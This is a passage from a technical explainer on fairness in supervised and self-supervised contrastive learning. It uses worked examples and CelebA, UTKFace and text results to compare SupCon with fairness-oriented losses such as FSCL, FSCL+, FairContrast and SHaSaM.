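$$\ell_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\ln\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_k/\tau)}$$

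The loss now pulls a photograph of a wavy-haired woman towards those of every other wavy-haired person in the batch and pushes it away from those of everyone with straight hair. The factor $1/|P(i)|$ averages over the positives, so an anchor from a common class doesn't count for more just because it has more positives. When Khosla and colleagues moved the average inside the logarithm, where the factor no longer affects the gradient, ImageNet accuracy fell from 78.7% to 67.4%.

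The contrastive loss first trains the encoder and projection head, and then a linear classifier learns the labels from the frozen representation. With the same kind of network, SupCon reached 78.7% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 78.2% for ordinary training and 70.2% for SimCLR. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 96.0%, 95.0% and 93.6%.

Unlike SimCLR, SupCon does not reward group information in itself, because when the label is hair type, it treats two people with the same hair type as positives whatever their sex. But it does reward group information when group and label are correlated.

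### When encoding the group costs nothing

An invented example shows why. Suppose the encoder and projection head give each person a vector of two numbers,

$$z = (y\cos a,\; s\sin a)$$

where $y$ is 1 for wavy hair and −1 for straight hair, and $s$ is 1 for women and −1 for men. The vector always has length 1. At $a = 0°$ it holds only the hair type, at 90° only the sex, and in between a mixture.

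Now suppose that every wavy-haired person in the batch is a woman and every straight-haired person is a man. Take a wavy-haired woman as the anchor, another as the positive and a straight-haired man as the negative. The anchor's similarity to the positive is $\cos^2 a + \sin^2 a = 1$, and its similarity to the negative is −1. At a temperature of 0.5 the SupCon loss is

$$-\ln\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+e^{-2}} = \ln(1+e^{-4}) \approx 0.018$$

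for every angle $a$. An encoder that detects only sex does exactly as well as one that detects only hair.

When the people compared break the pattern, with a wavy-haired man as the positive and a straight-haired woman as the negative, the two similarities are $\cos 2a$ and $-\cos 2a$, and the loss becomes $\ln(1+e^{-4\cos 2a})$. The loss is still 0.018 at 0°, but it rises to 0.69 at 45° and 4.02 at 90°, so even a few such comparisons make hair alone the best solution.

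That conclusion assumes that the encoder extracts hair type perfectly, which is untrue early in training and perhaps later. If hair contributes only $0.5y$ to the vector and a component that is the same for everybody fills the remaining length, the loss is 0.313 for both kinds of comparison. If the encoder then replaces part of the shared component with $0.5s$, the loss falls to 0.127 when sex matches hair and rises to 0.693 when it doesn't. With 95% of comparisons following the pattern, the average loss drops to 0.155, about half of what it was, but the encoder becomes worse for wavy-haired men and straight-haired women.

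### Two causes of unfairness in SupCon

Park, Lee and colleagues (2022) give a more general argument in *Fair Contrastive Learning for Facial Attribute Classification*. They measure group information by the mutual information between representation and group, which is how much knowing the representation reduces uncertainty about the group. By their theorem, the SupCon loss is lower at any point in training where this mutual information is higher.

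The theorem applies to an "ideally biased" dataset, which has $m$ equally common labels and $m$ groups. Each label is paired with a different group, which supplies $r$ times as many examples of that label as any other group does, where $r > m^2$. For example, if the labels are wavy and straight hair and the groups are women and men, the dataset must have more than four wavy-haired women for every wavy-haired man, and more than four straight-haired men for every straight-haired woman.

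CelebA doesn't meet this condition. The training pictures labelled attractive include 64,589 women and 19,014 men, a ratio of 3.4, but among the rest men outnumber women by only 1.6 to one. However, the threshold is stricter than necessary when there are two labels and two groups. The proof then requires only that same-label pairs that share a group outnumber same-label pairs that don't, which is true whenever $r$ isn't 1, because $r^2 + 1$ is then greater than $2r$.

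The theorem's other assumptions are more restrictive. As group information grows, similarities within a group must rise and similarities across groups must fall, by about the same proportion on average. The two kinds of similarity must also be nearly equal at the start, as they are in an encoder that has learned little about groups. In the two-number example at $a = 0°$, two wavy-haired women are already as similar as they can be, so adding sex to the vector only pushes wavy-haired women and men apart, which raises the loss. The theorem therefore explains why an encoder would start to learn group information, but not why it would keep it.

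The other cause that Park and colleagues identify is that larger subgroups get more weight in the loss. SupCon sums the loss over anchors, so a larger subgroup contributes more terms. The factor $1/|P(i)|$ corrects for the total number of positives but not for how they are divided between groups. Women make up 77% of the pictures labelled attractive, so in random batches about 60% of the anchor–positive pairs with that label are two women, 35% are a woman and a man, and only 5% are two men. Ordinary training also gives small subgroups less weight, but men would supply 23% of its terms for this label, a much larger share than the 5% of pairs that are two men.

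Park and colleagues argue that the larger subgroups therefore end up more compact, with members closer together, and better separated from people with the other label, so a classifier makes fewer mistakes on them. The paper's measurements of compactness compare two corrected versions of the loss, so they support this account of SupCon only indirectly. For SupCon itself, the paper has a two-dimensional plot of 50 pictures per subgroup, in which the representations split by sex as well as by the target label.

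### Gaps on CelebA

Park and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 network on CelebA with nine combinations of target label and sensitive attribute, three times each. For SupCon, they trained the encoder for 100 epochs (passes through the data) at a temperature of 0.1, then trained a small classifier on its frozen features. For ordinary training, they trained the encoder and classifier together. The table gives the average equalized odds gap and the accuracy.

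| Target label | Sensitive attribute | Gap, ordinary | Gap, SupCon | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, SupCon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | Sex | 27.8 | 30.5 | 79.6 | 80.5 |
| Attractive | Age | 16.8 | 21.7 | 79.8 | 80.1 |
| Big nose | Sex | 17.6 | 20.7 | 84.0 | 84.6 |
| Big nose | Age | 14.7 | 16.9 | 84.5 | 84.4 |
| Bags under eyes | Sex | 15.0 | 20.8 | 83.9 | 84.3 |
| Bags under eyes | Age | 12.7 | 10.8 | 83.8 | 84.0 |
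| Attractive and mouth open | Sex | 30.0 | 22.8 | 73.9 | 74.0 |
| Big nose and bags under eyes | Sex | 12.9 | 12.5 | 72.6 | 72.7 |
| Attractive | Sex and age | 31.3 | 24.4 | 79.5 | 81.7 |

SupCon had a larger gap than ordinary training in five of the six settings with a single target and a single sensitive attribute. It had a smaller one in the sixth and in all three settings that combined several targets or sensitive attributes. Every difference was larger than the standard deviation between runs except the 0.4 points for big nose and bags under eyes. Neither of the two causes would lead us to expect this pattern.

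Both SupCon and ordinary training leave large gaps on this dataset, and the experiments don't show that SupCon is generally less fair. SupCon is slightly more accurate in eight of the nine settings, but this doesn't predict which method will have the larger gap.

Training the encoder without the target labels did not solve the problem either. With SimCLR, the gap for attractiveness and sex was 29.4 points and the accuracy was 75.7%. For big nose and sex, the gap was 16.4 points, slightly smaller than with either supervised method, and the accuracy was 82.0%. The classifier trained on the SimCLR features still learns from the biased labels, and the features evidently contain enough group information for it to use.

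### Easy features crowd out others

How much group information an encoder learns also depends on which other features are available. In feature suppression, the encoder learns only some of the useful features in the data, usually the ones that are easy to learn.

Chen and colleagues met an instance while designing SimCLR. Two crops of one photograph tend to have similar colours, so a network can match them by colour alone without learning what the picture shows. This is why SimCLR distorts colours. Raising the distortion from an eighth of its normal strength to full strength increased ImageNet accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2%. (The same change made a supervised network slightly worse.)

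*Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume*, a 2026 paper on audio, recounts 2021 experiments in which a few bits of easily learned information, shared between views, could entirely prevent an encoder from learning competing features. *Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026) describes training SimCLR on CIFAR-10 pictures with a different watermark in the corner of each. Once the network found the watermark, the loss dropped quickly to zero, which left little training signal for learning features of dogs or horses.

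In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) proved that better optimisation does not fix this in an idealised case with independent, uniformly distributed features and unlimited negatives. For any one feature, some encoders that ignore it and some that separate its values both reach the lowest possible loss. The loss alone therefore doesn't determine which kind of encoder training will find.

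Robinson and colleagues then trained 33 SimCLR encoders on artificial pictures that vary in colour, shape and texture, with ten possible values for each. Encoders with a lower loss gave better predictions of colour but worse predictions of shape and texture. At high temperatures the encoders represented colour well and the other two features badly, and at low temperatures they did the reverse. Choosing negatives that were harder to tell from the anchor produced a similar trade-off.

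A related theorem explains the trade-off. If the anchor, the positive and all the negatives share a feature, that feature can't help tell them apart, so the best encoder doesn't encode it. This suggests removing group information by comparing each person only with others from the same group, as several of the corrected losses do. Robinson and colleagues wanted to preserve features, so they instead proposed moving the positives and negatives in representation space to weaken whichever features the encoder is using, then training on the altered vectors alongside the originals.

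A model can therefore suppress group information as easily as it can suppress the features a developer needs. *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (2026), which applies its method to diagnosing a type of leukaemia, defines suppression relative to a chosen list of target features. Suppression harms fairness when sex is easy to see and the evidence for the target label is subtle. The encoder then represents sex well and the evidence poorly, so a classifier trained on those features has to rely on sex instead.

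Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, use a linear model and a closely related loss to identify two conditions under which label-free training suppresses useful features. They study the encoder with the smallest weights among those that reach the lowest loss, because gradient descent tends to favour simple solutions. This encoder drops useful features if its output has too few dimensions, or if the random alterations preserve irrelevant features better than relevant ones. More output dimensions and better-chosen alterations both help.

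### Class collapse

Supervised contrastive learning can also fail through class collapse, in which all examples with the same label get the same representation. Xue and colleagues illustrate this with dogs and cats, some fluffy and some not. A collapsed encoder separates dogs from cats, but no linear classifier on its features can tell which animals are fluffy better than chance.

They prove that minimising their version of the supervised loss always collapses the training examples. On test data, however, some encoders with the lowest loss still separate fluffy from non-fluffy animals, though the one with the smallest weights does not. In their experiments, the linear model learned both features early on, and by epoch 45 the four kinds of test example were clearly separated. With further training, it lost the fluffiness feature and the kinds within each class merged.

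If the subclass were sex instead of fluffiness, this failure would reduce the equalized odds gap to zero, because women and men with the same label would get the same vector. But the theory assumes that every combination of class and subclass is equally common. In biased data, the encoder may not identify the target label well enough to collapse correctly on new images, and the SupCon gaps on CelebA are far from zero.

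Collapse also leaves a representation that can't be used for other tasks. Xue and colleagues prove that a weighted sum of the supervised and unsupervised losses can avoid both collapse and suppression, and they present it as the better choice. Because this combined loss is designed to keep subclass features, it would presumably keep group features too.

### Group gaps after self-supervised pretraining

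Developers often begin with self-supervised training, which means training a model on a large dataset without human labels. They then fine-tune the model by continuing the training on a smaller labelled set. Self-supervised training could plausibly help fairness, because labels can carry human prejudice and an encoder that never sees them can't copy it. But the data themselves have biases, and fine-tuning still requires labels.

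Yfantidou, Spathis and colleagues (2024), in *Using Self-supervised Learning Can Improve Model Fairness*, tested the idea on three datasets of health and behaviour records. They adapted SimCLR to signals measured over time, using rescaled and inverted copies as the altered views, and compared it with supervised training of a similar three-layer network. They fine-tuned in steps, first training only the head, then also the encoder's last layer, and so on towards the input.

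They measure fairness by taking the ratio between two groups' rates, such as the rates of positive predictions, and calculating its distance from 1. If 12% of one group and 20% of another get a positive prediction, the ratio is 0.6 and the distance is 0.4. They treat a distance below 0.2 as acceptable.

In some fine-tuning setups, the self-supervised model improved on this measure by up to 30% with a 2% loss in performance. Its fairness also improved faster as labelled data increased. The 30% is the maximum from a comparison of more than 100 models, so a typical gain is probably smaller. Yfantidou and colleagues say it would be an oversimplification to call self-supervised learning inherently fair.

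Results on images are more mixed. *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* (2022) reports an advantage for label-free training on random internet images. That advantage comes from the data as well as the method, since the usual comparison is with networks trained on ImageNet, and those work poorly on images from non-Western countries.

Sirotkin, Carballeira and Escudero-Viñolo (2022), in *A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning*, held the data and the network fixed. They took 11 self-supervised models, all trained on ImageNet with the same architecture, and ran 39 tests modelled on psychologists' tests of implicit association. One test asks whether pictures of overweight people have representations closer to unpleasant images, and pictures of thin people to pleasant ones, than chance would produce. If $t$ is a picture of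 a person, and $A$ and $B$ are the sets of pleasant and unpleasant images, the basic quantity is

$$s(t) = \operatorname*{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(t,a) - \operatorname*{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(t,b)$$

The test compares the total of $s$ for one set of people with the total for the other, then shuffles the people between the sets up to 10,000 times to estimate how often a difference that large arises by chance.

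In 39 tests at a significance threshold of 0.01, the contrastive models showed between 8 and 12 biased associations, where fewer than one would be expected by chance. A model trained to tell how far a picture had been rotated showed none, and one trained by clustering pictures showed two. Sirotkin and colleagues conclude that contrastive models are more prone to such associations. Their contrastive category includes BYOL, which uses no negatives, so the negatives may not be responsible. Most of the contrastive models were also more accurate than the others, although the researchers found no strict link between accuracy and the number of biases. The tests don't show whether a classifier built on the features would make more mistakes for one group.

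*A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers* (2023) found that models trained on the same images could have opposite biases, and that the training objective, architecture and model size each had a significant effect on these biases.

In speech recognition, differences between speaker groups seem to arise before fine-tuning. *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings* (2026) trained probes to recognise phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, from the features of self-supervised models. The differences between groups followed the same patterns in the pretrained models as in versions fine-tuned for transcription. According to *Where Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Become Unfair?* (2026), the best recognisers trained from the start on labelled speech are more accurate but less fair than fine-tuned self-supervised models, and no training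 method has eliminated the gap between speaker groups.

In *FairSSL*, Cheong, Mogharabin and colleagues (2026) describe the evidence on fairness as contradictory or inconclusive for models that combine several kinds of data, such as video and sound. They argue that contrastive training on two kinds of data keeps what the two share and can discard information found in only one, which may amplify bias if that information matters more for some people. *From Global to Local* (2025) studied CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and found no consistent relationship between the gap between groups before fine-tuning and the gap after it.

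## Contrastive losses that use both task labels and group labels

SupCon can reward an encoder for detecting group membership when group and label are correlated. Park and colleagues removed this reward by changing which examples count as negatives. Other methods change the positives, add a second loss, or choose the examples more carefully. All of these methods need both a group label and a target label for each training example.

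### Negatives from the anchor's own group

The Fair Supervised Contrastive Loss (FSCL) keeps SupCon's positives, which are all the other views with the anchor's label, whatever their group. Its negatives have a different label but belong to the anchor's own group. For a wavy-haired woman, the positives are wavy-haired women and men, and the negatives are straight-haired women. Straight-haired men play no part in her term of the loss. With $P(i)$ as the positives and $N(i)$ as these negatives, the loss for anchor $i$ is

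$$\ell_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\ln\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{n\in N(i)}\exp(z_i\cdot z_n/\tau)}$$

The denominator contains only negatives, so the fraction is no longer a probability and the loss can fall below zero.

The earlier two-number example, $z = (y\cos a,\; s\sin a)$, shows the effect. At 0° the vector holds only hair type, and at 90° only sex. Take a wavy-haired woman as the anchor and a straight-haired woman as the negative, whose similarity to the anchor is $-\cos 2a$. If the positive is a wavy-haired man, the similarity is $\cos 2a$, and at a temperature of 0.5 the loss is

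$$-\frac{\cos 2a-(-\cos 2a)}{0.5} = -\frac{2\cos 2a}{0.5}$$

If the positive is another wavy-haired woman, the similarity is always 1 and the loss is $-2(1+\cos 2a)$.

| Angle | Loss, positive is a man | Loss, positive is a woman |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | −4 | −4 |
| 30° | −2 | −3 |
| 45° | 0 | −2 |
| 90° | 4 | 0 |

Any angle above 0° raises the FSCL loss in both cases, but the SupCon loss is the same at every angle when sex and hair type match perfectly.

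In the earlier variant with weakly detected hair type, adding $0.5s$ to the vector about halved the average SupCon loss when 95% of comparisons followed the pattern. Under FSCL, the same change leaves the loss at −1 when the positive is a woman and raises it from −1 to 0 when the positive is a man, so adding sex does not lower the loss, however strong the correlation.

The one exception is a perfect correlation. If every straight-haired person is a man, a wavy-haired woman has no negatives and her loss is undefined. Park and colleagues avoided this case when they tested FSCL on pictures of cats and dogs with fur colour as the sensitive attribute. Earlier work had used a training set in which, for example, every cat was black. Park and colleagues considered that task almost unsolvable with only one species label and one colour label per picture, so they kept the unusual combinations but made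 them five times rarer.

### Equal weight for every subgroup

SupCon also gives larger subgroups more weight, and FSCL doesn't fix this. FSCL+ therefore averages the loss over the anchors in each subgroup before adding up the subgroups, and for each anchor it averages separately over the positives from each group.

Among the CelebA faces labelled attractive, FSCL+ cuts the share of weight on anchor–positive pairs of two women from about 60% to 25%. It raises the share on mixed pairs from 35% to 50% and on pairs of two men from 5% to 25%. As an anchor, each man labelled attractive gets about 3.4 times as much weight as each woman labelled attractive. This resembles resampling, except that the rare pictures get more weight instead of appearing more often.

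To see how this affects the features, Park and colleagues split the CelebA test pictures into eight subgroups by attractiveness, sex and age. For each subgroup, they measured how similar its members' representations were to one another and to those of people with the other label. They scaled each set of eight values to add up to 1, so the average is 0.125. The standard deviation of the within-subgroup similarities was 0.084 with FSCL, about two thirds of the average, and 0.038 with FSCL+. For similarity to the other label, it fell from 0.031 to 0.024. The subgroups became much more alike in compactness and slightly more alike in separation from the other label.

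### Results on CelebA

Park and colleagues compared both losses with SupCon on nine combinations of target label and sensitive attribute, using the same network, temperature and classifier for each loss. All figures are averages over three runs.

| Target label | Sensitive attribute | Gap, SupCon | Gap, FSCL | Gap, FSCL+ | Accuracy, SupCon | Accuracy, FSCL | Accuracy, FSCL+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
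| Attractive | Sex | 30.5 | 11.5 | 6.5 | 80.5 | 79.1 | 79.1 |
| Attractive | Age | 21.7 | 13.0 | 12.4 | 80.1 | 79.1 | 79.1 |
| Big nose | Sex | 20.7 | 7.0 | 4.7 | 84.6 | 82.1 | 82.9 |
| Big nose | Age | 16.9 | 6.4 | 4.8 | 84.4 | 83.8 | 84.1 |
| Bags under eyes | Sex | 20.8 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 84.3 | 82.7 | 83.4 |
| Bags under eyes | Age | 10.8 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 83.5 |
| Attractive and mouth open | Sex | 22.8 | 8.1 | 3.6 | 74.0 | 74.1 | 74.8 |
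| Big nose and bags under eyes | Sex | 12.5 | 6.8 | 2.5 | 72.7 | 71.1 | 70.8 |
| Attractive | Sex and age | 24.4 | 19.9 | 17.0 | 81.7 | 79.4 | 77.2 |

The average equalized odds gap fell from 20.1 points with SupCon to 8.7 with FSCL and 6.2 with FSCL+, so most of the improvement came from the choice of negatives. FSCL+ had a smaller gap than FSCL in every setting, and its accuracy was the same or higher in seven of the nine. The result was weakest when sex and age were combined, with a gap of 17.0 points and accuracy 4.5 points lower than with SupCon.

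In all nine settings, FSCL+ also had the smallest gap of the methods compared. For attractiveness and sex, the distillation method MFD came closest, with a gap of 7.4 points and an accuracy of 78.0%. MFD trains one network to produce features whose distribution for each group matches a first network's features averaged over the groups. Group DRO with early stopping had a smaller gap, 4.0 points, but its accuracy was only 74.7%.

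Combining SupCon with adversarial training reduced the gap only to 21.0 points and lowered accuracy to 76.6%. Adding adversarial training to FSCL+ raised the gap from 6.5 to 9.0 points, whereas balancing the training data with artificial faces reduced the FSCL+ gap to 4.2 points, with 79.6% accuracy.

In another test, Park and colleagues kept training the encoder while they trained the classifier, again with an adversary. The gap for FSCL+ rose to 20.5 points, almost the same as for SupCon trained the same way (20.0). They suspect the second round of training made the representation biased again. So a developer who continues to train an FSCL+ encoder on a new task can't assume it will stay fair.

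Park and colleagues report accuracy only for everyone together, so it is unclear whether the gap closed through levelling down. They also don't train a probe on the features. Their evidence that the representation holds less group information is a two-dimensional plot in which the FSCL+ features separate by attractiveness but not visibly by sex. *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025) found a much smaller benefit. On a CelebA hair task, the accuracy gap between the sexes was 5.73 points with FSCL+ and 6.32 points with ordinary training.

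### Stronger imbalance

Park and colleagues used UTKFace to test how the losses perform as the link between label and group grows stronger. The network predicted sex, and the sensitive attribute was ethnicity (white or not) or age (over 35 or not). One group in the training data had two, three or four times as many men as women, and the other had the reverse. At the four-to-one ratio, the 10,000 training pictures included 4,000 white men and 1,000 white women. The test set had equal numbers in every subgroup.

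The gap grew with the imbalance for all the methods, but FSCL+ had the smallest gap at every level, and its lead widened as the imbalance increased. Its accuracy stayed close to SupCon's for ethnicity and was the highest of all the methods for age.

On the cat and dog images, both new losses gave higher accuracy than ordinary training and SupCon. That test set was balanced too, which also helped selective mixup in the experiments by Teney and colleagues.

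### Subtracting a second contrastive loss

An earlier method keeps all the comparisons and adds a second set. Shen, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning for Fair Representations*, combined three losses: the ordinary classification loss, a SupCon loss in which examples with the same target label are positives, and a SupCon loss in which examples from the same group are positives. They subtract the last one, so training pushes members of a group apart and mixes the groups together:

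$$\alpha\, L_{\text{class}} + \beta\,\big(L_{\text{label}} - L_{\text{group}}\big)$$

The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are settings that the developer tunes.

The subtraction simplifies more than the formula suggests. Both contrastive losses have the same denominator, which covers every other example in the batch, so it cancels. For an anchor $i$, the difference is

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\Big[\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{same group}} z_i\cdot z_k \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{same label}} z_i\cdot z_k\Big]$$

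The temperature now only rescales the term, as $\beta$ does, and no longer concentrates the push on the most similar negatives.

Examples that share both the anchor's label and its group appear in both averages, and they cancel out when the two sets are the same size. The remaining terms pull the anchor towards people with the same label from the other group and push it away from people in its own group with the other label, much as FSCL does. But the stronger the correlation, the fewer such people there are. In the two-number example, if a share $p$ of the people with the anchor's label also belong to its group, and the same share of its group has its label, the difference is $-4(1-p)\cos 2a$. When $p$ is 0.8, the difference rises only from −0.8 at 0° to −0.4 at 30°. With a perfect correlation it is zero at every angle, which leaves only the classification loss.

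Shen and colleagues trained a two-layer encoder on top of frozen features from existing language and image models. They averaged ten runs on each of four tasks:

- The first was to classify tweets as happy or sad, with the writer's dialect, African American or Standard American English, as the sensitive attribute.
- The second was to detect hate speech in tweets, with the writer's age as the sensitive attribute.
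- The third was to predict which of 28 professions a short biography describes, with sex as the sensitive attribute.
- The fourth was to recognise which of 12 kinds of activity a picture shows, again with sex as the sensitive attribute.

For each target label, their gap measure takes the difference in the classifier's accuracy between groups, then combines these differences as a root mean square. They used a linear probe to test whether the group could be recovered from the representation.

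| Task | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, contrastive | Gap, ordinary | Gap, contrastive | Probe, ordinary | Probe, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet sentiment | 72.1 | 75.8 | 40.2 | 13.9 | 85.8 | 55.8 |
| Hate speech | 85.0 | 83.6 | 18.0 | 13.5 | 62.7 | 52.8 |
| 28 professions | 82.2 | 81.7 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 99.2 | 75.2 |
| 12 activities | 59.0 | 57.1 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 72.8 | 64.4 |
| Nurse or surgeon | 96.6 | 94.6 | 16.7 | 4.9 | 99.1 | 85.6 |

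The method worked best on the tweets. In the training data, 80% of the happy tweets were in one dialect and 80% of the sad ones in the other, while the test data were balanced. Adversarial training, a comparison method, left a gap of 30.6 points on the tweets. On hate speech and activities, the contrastive method was no better than iterative null-space projection, which left gaps of 13.4 and 10.5 points. Null-space projection repeatedly trains a linear probe for the group and removes the direction that the probe uses.

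For the professions, the probe's accuracy fell by 24 points, but the gap didn't change. Shen and colleagues suggest that with many classes it is hard to separate all of them and mix the groups at the same time. To test this, they kept only nurses and surgeons, two professions with strong gender stereotypes, and the gap fell from 16.7 to 4.9 points, compared with 10.4 for adversarial training. They tested only linear probes and acknowledge that a nonlinear one might still recover the group.

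### Positives from the other group

FSCL does not change SupCon's positives, but a method can also reduce group information by choosing which positives to use. *FairContrast* (Tayebi, Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to tables of personal data. Random crops and colour changes don't apply to such data, so the positive has to be another person's record.

Under their rule, an anchor from the privileged group with a favourable outcome, such as a man with a high income, gets a random positive from the other group with the same outcome, here a woman with a high income. All other anchors get a positive from their own subgroup, so a woman with a low income is paired with another woman with a low income. Training minimises a weighted sum of the classification loss and a contrastive loss. In the supervised version, the negatives are people with the other label.

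Tayebi and colleagues tested the method on Adult and on two datasets with age as the sensitive attribute, a German credit dataset of 1,000 people and a dataset of about 50,000 patients. They report average accuracy and the largest demographic parity gap over five runs. FCRL, one of their baselines, limits the mutual information between the representation and the group.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, FCRL | Accuracy, FairContrast | Gap, ordinary | Gap, FCRL | Gap, FairContrast |
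|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84.5 | 83.3 | 84.4 | 18.6 | 16.0 | 2.6 |
| German credit | 78.5 | 72.4 | 78.0 | 31.3 | 10.4 | 1.0 |
| Patients | 84.6 | 78.3 | 84.3 | 64.7 | 44.1 | 41.4 |

On Adult, the gap nearly disappeared and accuracy fell by 0.1 points. Tayebi and colleagues also tried using the anchor's record with the sex changed as the positive, which left a gap of 16.4 points. This fits the earlier point about redundant encodings, since the other columns still reveal a person's sex. The German dataset is so small that a few decisions can shift the gap by several points, so its 1.0-point gap needs confirmation. The baselines didn't include FSCL or Shen and colleagues' method, so we don't know whether the one-sided pairing rule is better than either.

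The theory behind the rule has a problem. For anchors with a favourable outcome, let $\pi$ be the share of pairs that join two groups, $Z$ and $Z^+$ the representations of a pair, $Y$ the label and $S$ the group. Tayebi and colleagues derive

$$I(Z;Z^+) = I(Z;Y) + (1-\pi)\,I(Z;S\mid Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information. Contrastive training increases the left side, so it should also encourage the group information in the last term unless every pair joins two groups. But their theorem gives that term a minus sign and concludes that training penalises group information. By their own equation, more cross-group pairs only weaken the reward for group information. The measured gaps are still evidence that the method works, but the theorem doesn't explain them.

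### Choosing hard examples

The methods so far use whichever examples happen to be in the batch, but many of these comparisons are easy and teach the encoder little. Majee and Iyer (2026), in *SHASAM*, choose the examples instead. At each training step, their program picks one subgroup at random, such as wavy-haired women, and selects three sets of 16 pictures:

- The anchors are a varied selection of wavy-haired women.
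- The positives are wavy-haired men, chosen to be as unlike the anchors as possible.
- The negatives are straight-haired women, chosen to be as similar to the anchors as possible.

The sets are always the same size, so a rare subgroup gets as much space in its batch as a common one. Searching every possible set would take too long, so the program builds each set by repeatedly adding the most useful picture. The scoring functions are submodular, meaning a picture adds less to the score as the set grows. For standard functions of this kind, this greedy search is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible score.

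The loss also compares sets instead of pairs. For each picture in the batch, the program finds its similarity to the nearest anchor, the nearest negative and the nearest positive. The picture's contribution is

$$\max\big(\min(\text{anchor},\,\text{negative})-\text{positive},\;0\big)$$

For example, if the similarities are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the contribution is 0.2. If the nearest positive had a similarity of 0.8, the contribution would be zero. In the two-number example, each straight-haired woman contributes $1-\cos 2a$, which is 0 at 0° and 0.5 at 30°, so the loss penalises group information as FSCL does. However, an encoder that gave every picture the same vector would also have a loss of zero. The trained encoders evidently don't do this, but the formula doesn't explain why.

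Majee and Iyer compared SHaSaM with FSCL+ on eight of the nine CelebA settings. On average, SHaSaM had a gap of 5.5 points and an accuracy of 81.8%, compared with 6.6 points and 80.0% for FSCL+. The largest reduction in the gap was 2.5 points, for attractiveness with age as the sensitive attribute, and in one setting the gap didn't change. For attractiveness and sex, SHaSaM had a gap of 5.5 points and an accuracy of 81.3%, compared with 79.6% accuracy for ordinary training. Majee and Iyer mark the FSCL+ results as their own re-implementation, but the figures and standard deviations are identical to those Park and colleagues reported, so some of the difference could come from the training setup.

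They also tested the selection step and the loss separately. The table gives the equalized odds gap for attractiveness.

| Sensitive attribute | Examples | SupCon loss | FSCL+ loss | SHaSaM loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Random | 30.5 | 6.5 | 5.7 |
| Sex | Selected | 24.6 | 5.9 | 5.6 |
| Age | Random | 21.7 | 12.4 | 9.0 |
| Age | Selected | 14.3 | 9.9 | 9.9 |

Selection helped SupCon most, as expected, since it also balances the batches. With the SHaSaM loss, selection made almost no difference for sex, and for age, random examples gave a smaller gap. Selection also takes time, but SHaSaM needed only about 20 passes, each through a fifth of the data, while FSCL+ needed 100 full passes.

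Majee and Iyer also measured demographic parity, in separate tests on attractiveness and sex. FSCL+ reduced the equal opportunity gap from 14.4 points with ordinary training to 0.8, but the demographic parity gap only from 32.5 to 26.0. SHaSaM's demographic parity gap was 25.8. In the CelebA training data, 68% of women and 28% of men have the label "attractive", and both losses encourage similar predictions among people with the same label. The losses are therefore a poor choice for a developer who thinks the labels are unfair.

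### Empty subgroups and many attributes

FSCL takes an anchor's negatives from the people in the batch who share its group but not its label. When sex is the only sensitive attribute, a random batch of 128 CelebA pictures almost always includes every combination of sex and label. When groups combine sex and age, some combinations are rare. Only 1,719 of the 162,770 training pictures show older men labelled attractive, so about 26% of batches contain none, and the older men labelled unattractive in those batches have no negatives. Another 35% of batches contain exactly one such picture, and FSCL+ gives it as much total weight as the 48 or so young, attractive women. This may be one reason why FSCL+ did worst when sex and age were combined, though Park and colleagues don't test this.

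SHaSaM avoids empty subgroups by deliberately choosing the examples in each set, but it still needs enough examples per set. Reducing the set size from 16 to 8 raised its gap for attractiveness and sex from 5.6 to 7.0 points, which is worse than FSCL+. Increasing the size to 24 gave a gap of 5.5 points.

Adding attributes quickly makes the problem worse. Five yes-or-no attributes define 32 groups. If they were all the same size, a batch of 128 pictures would have four from each, and an anchor would have about two negatives instead of the 64 it would have under SupCon. In *Conditional Supervised Contrastive Learning for Fair Text Classification*, Chi, Chang and colleagues (2022) use a related loss to pursue equalized odds on text, and warn that uneven intersectional groups make negatives hard to sample. *An Attention-based Framework for Fair Contrastive Learning* (2024) makes the same point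 about attributes that are continuous or have many values. A developer can merge the values, as most of these studies do with age, but then the loss ignores any differences within the merged group.

### Missing group labels

Many datasets record the group of only some people, or of nobody. Park and colleagues simulated this by hiding the sex labels of most CelebA pictures, then tried two remedies. The first applies FSCL+ to the pictures with a sex label and SupCon to the rest. The second trains a classifier on the pictures with a sex label, uses it to guess the missing labels, and applies FSCL+ to all the pictures. The table gives the results for attractiveness.

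| Share with a sex label | Gap, SupCon for the rest | Gap, guessed labels | Accuracy, SupCon for the rest | Accuracy, guessed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13.4 | 12.8 | 79.3 | 79.4 |
| 25% | 18.7 | 13.4 | 80.0 | 79.5 |
| 10% | 20.7 | 16.5 | 80.2 | 79.6 |
| 5% | 23.4 | 18.8 | 80.6 | 78.5 |

The gap was 6.5 points with all the group labels and 30.5 with none (plain SupCon). Guessing the missing labels reduced the gap by 0.6 points when half the pictures had a label, and by 4.2 to 5.3 points when fewer did. With 5% of the labels, about 8,100 pictures, guessing gave a smaller gap and higher accuracy than SupCon with adversarial training and all the labels. But even with guessing, losing half the labels doubled the gap, which is surprising because sex is usually easy to recognise from a face.

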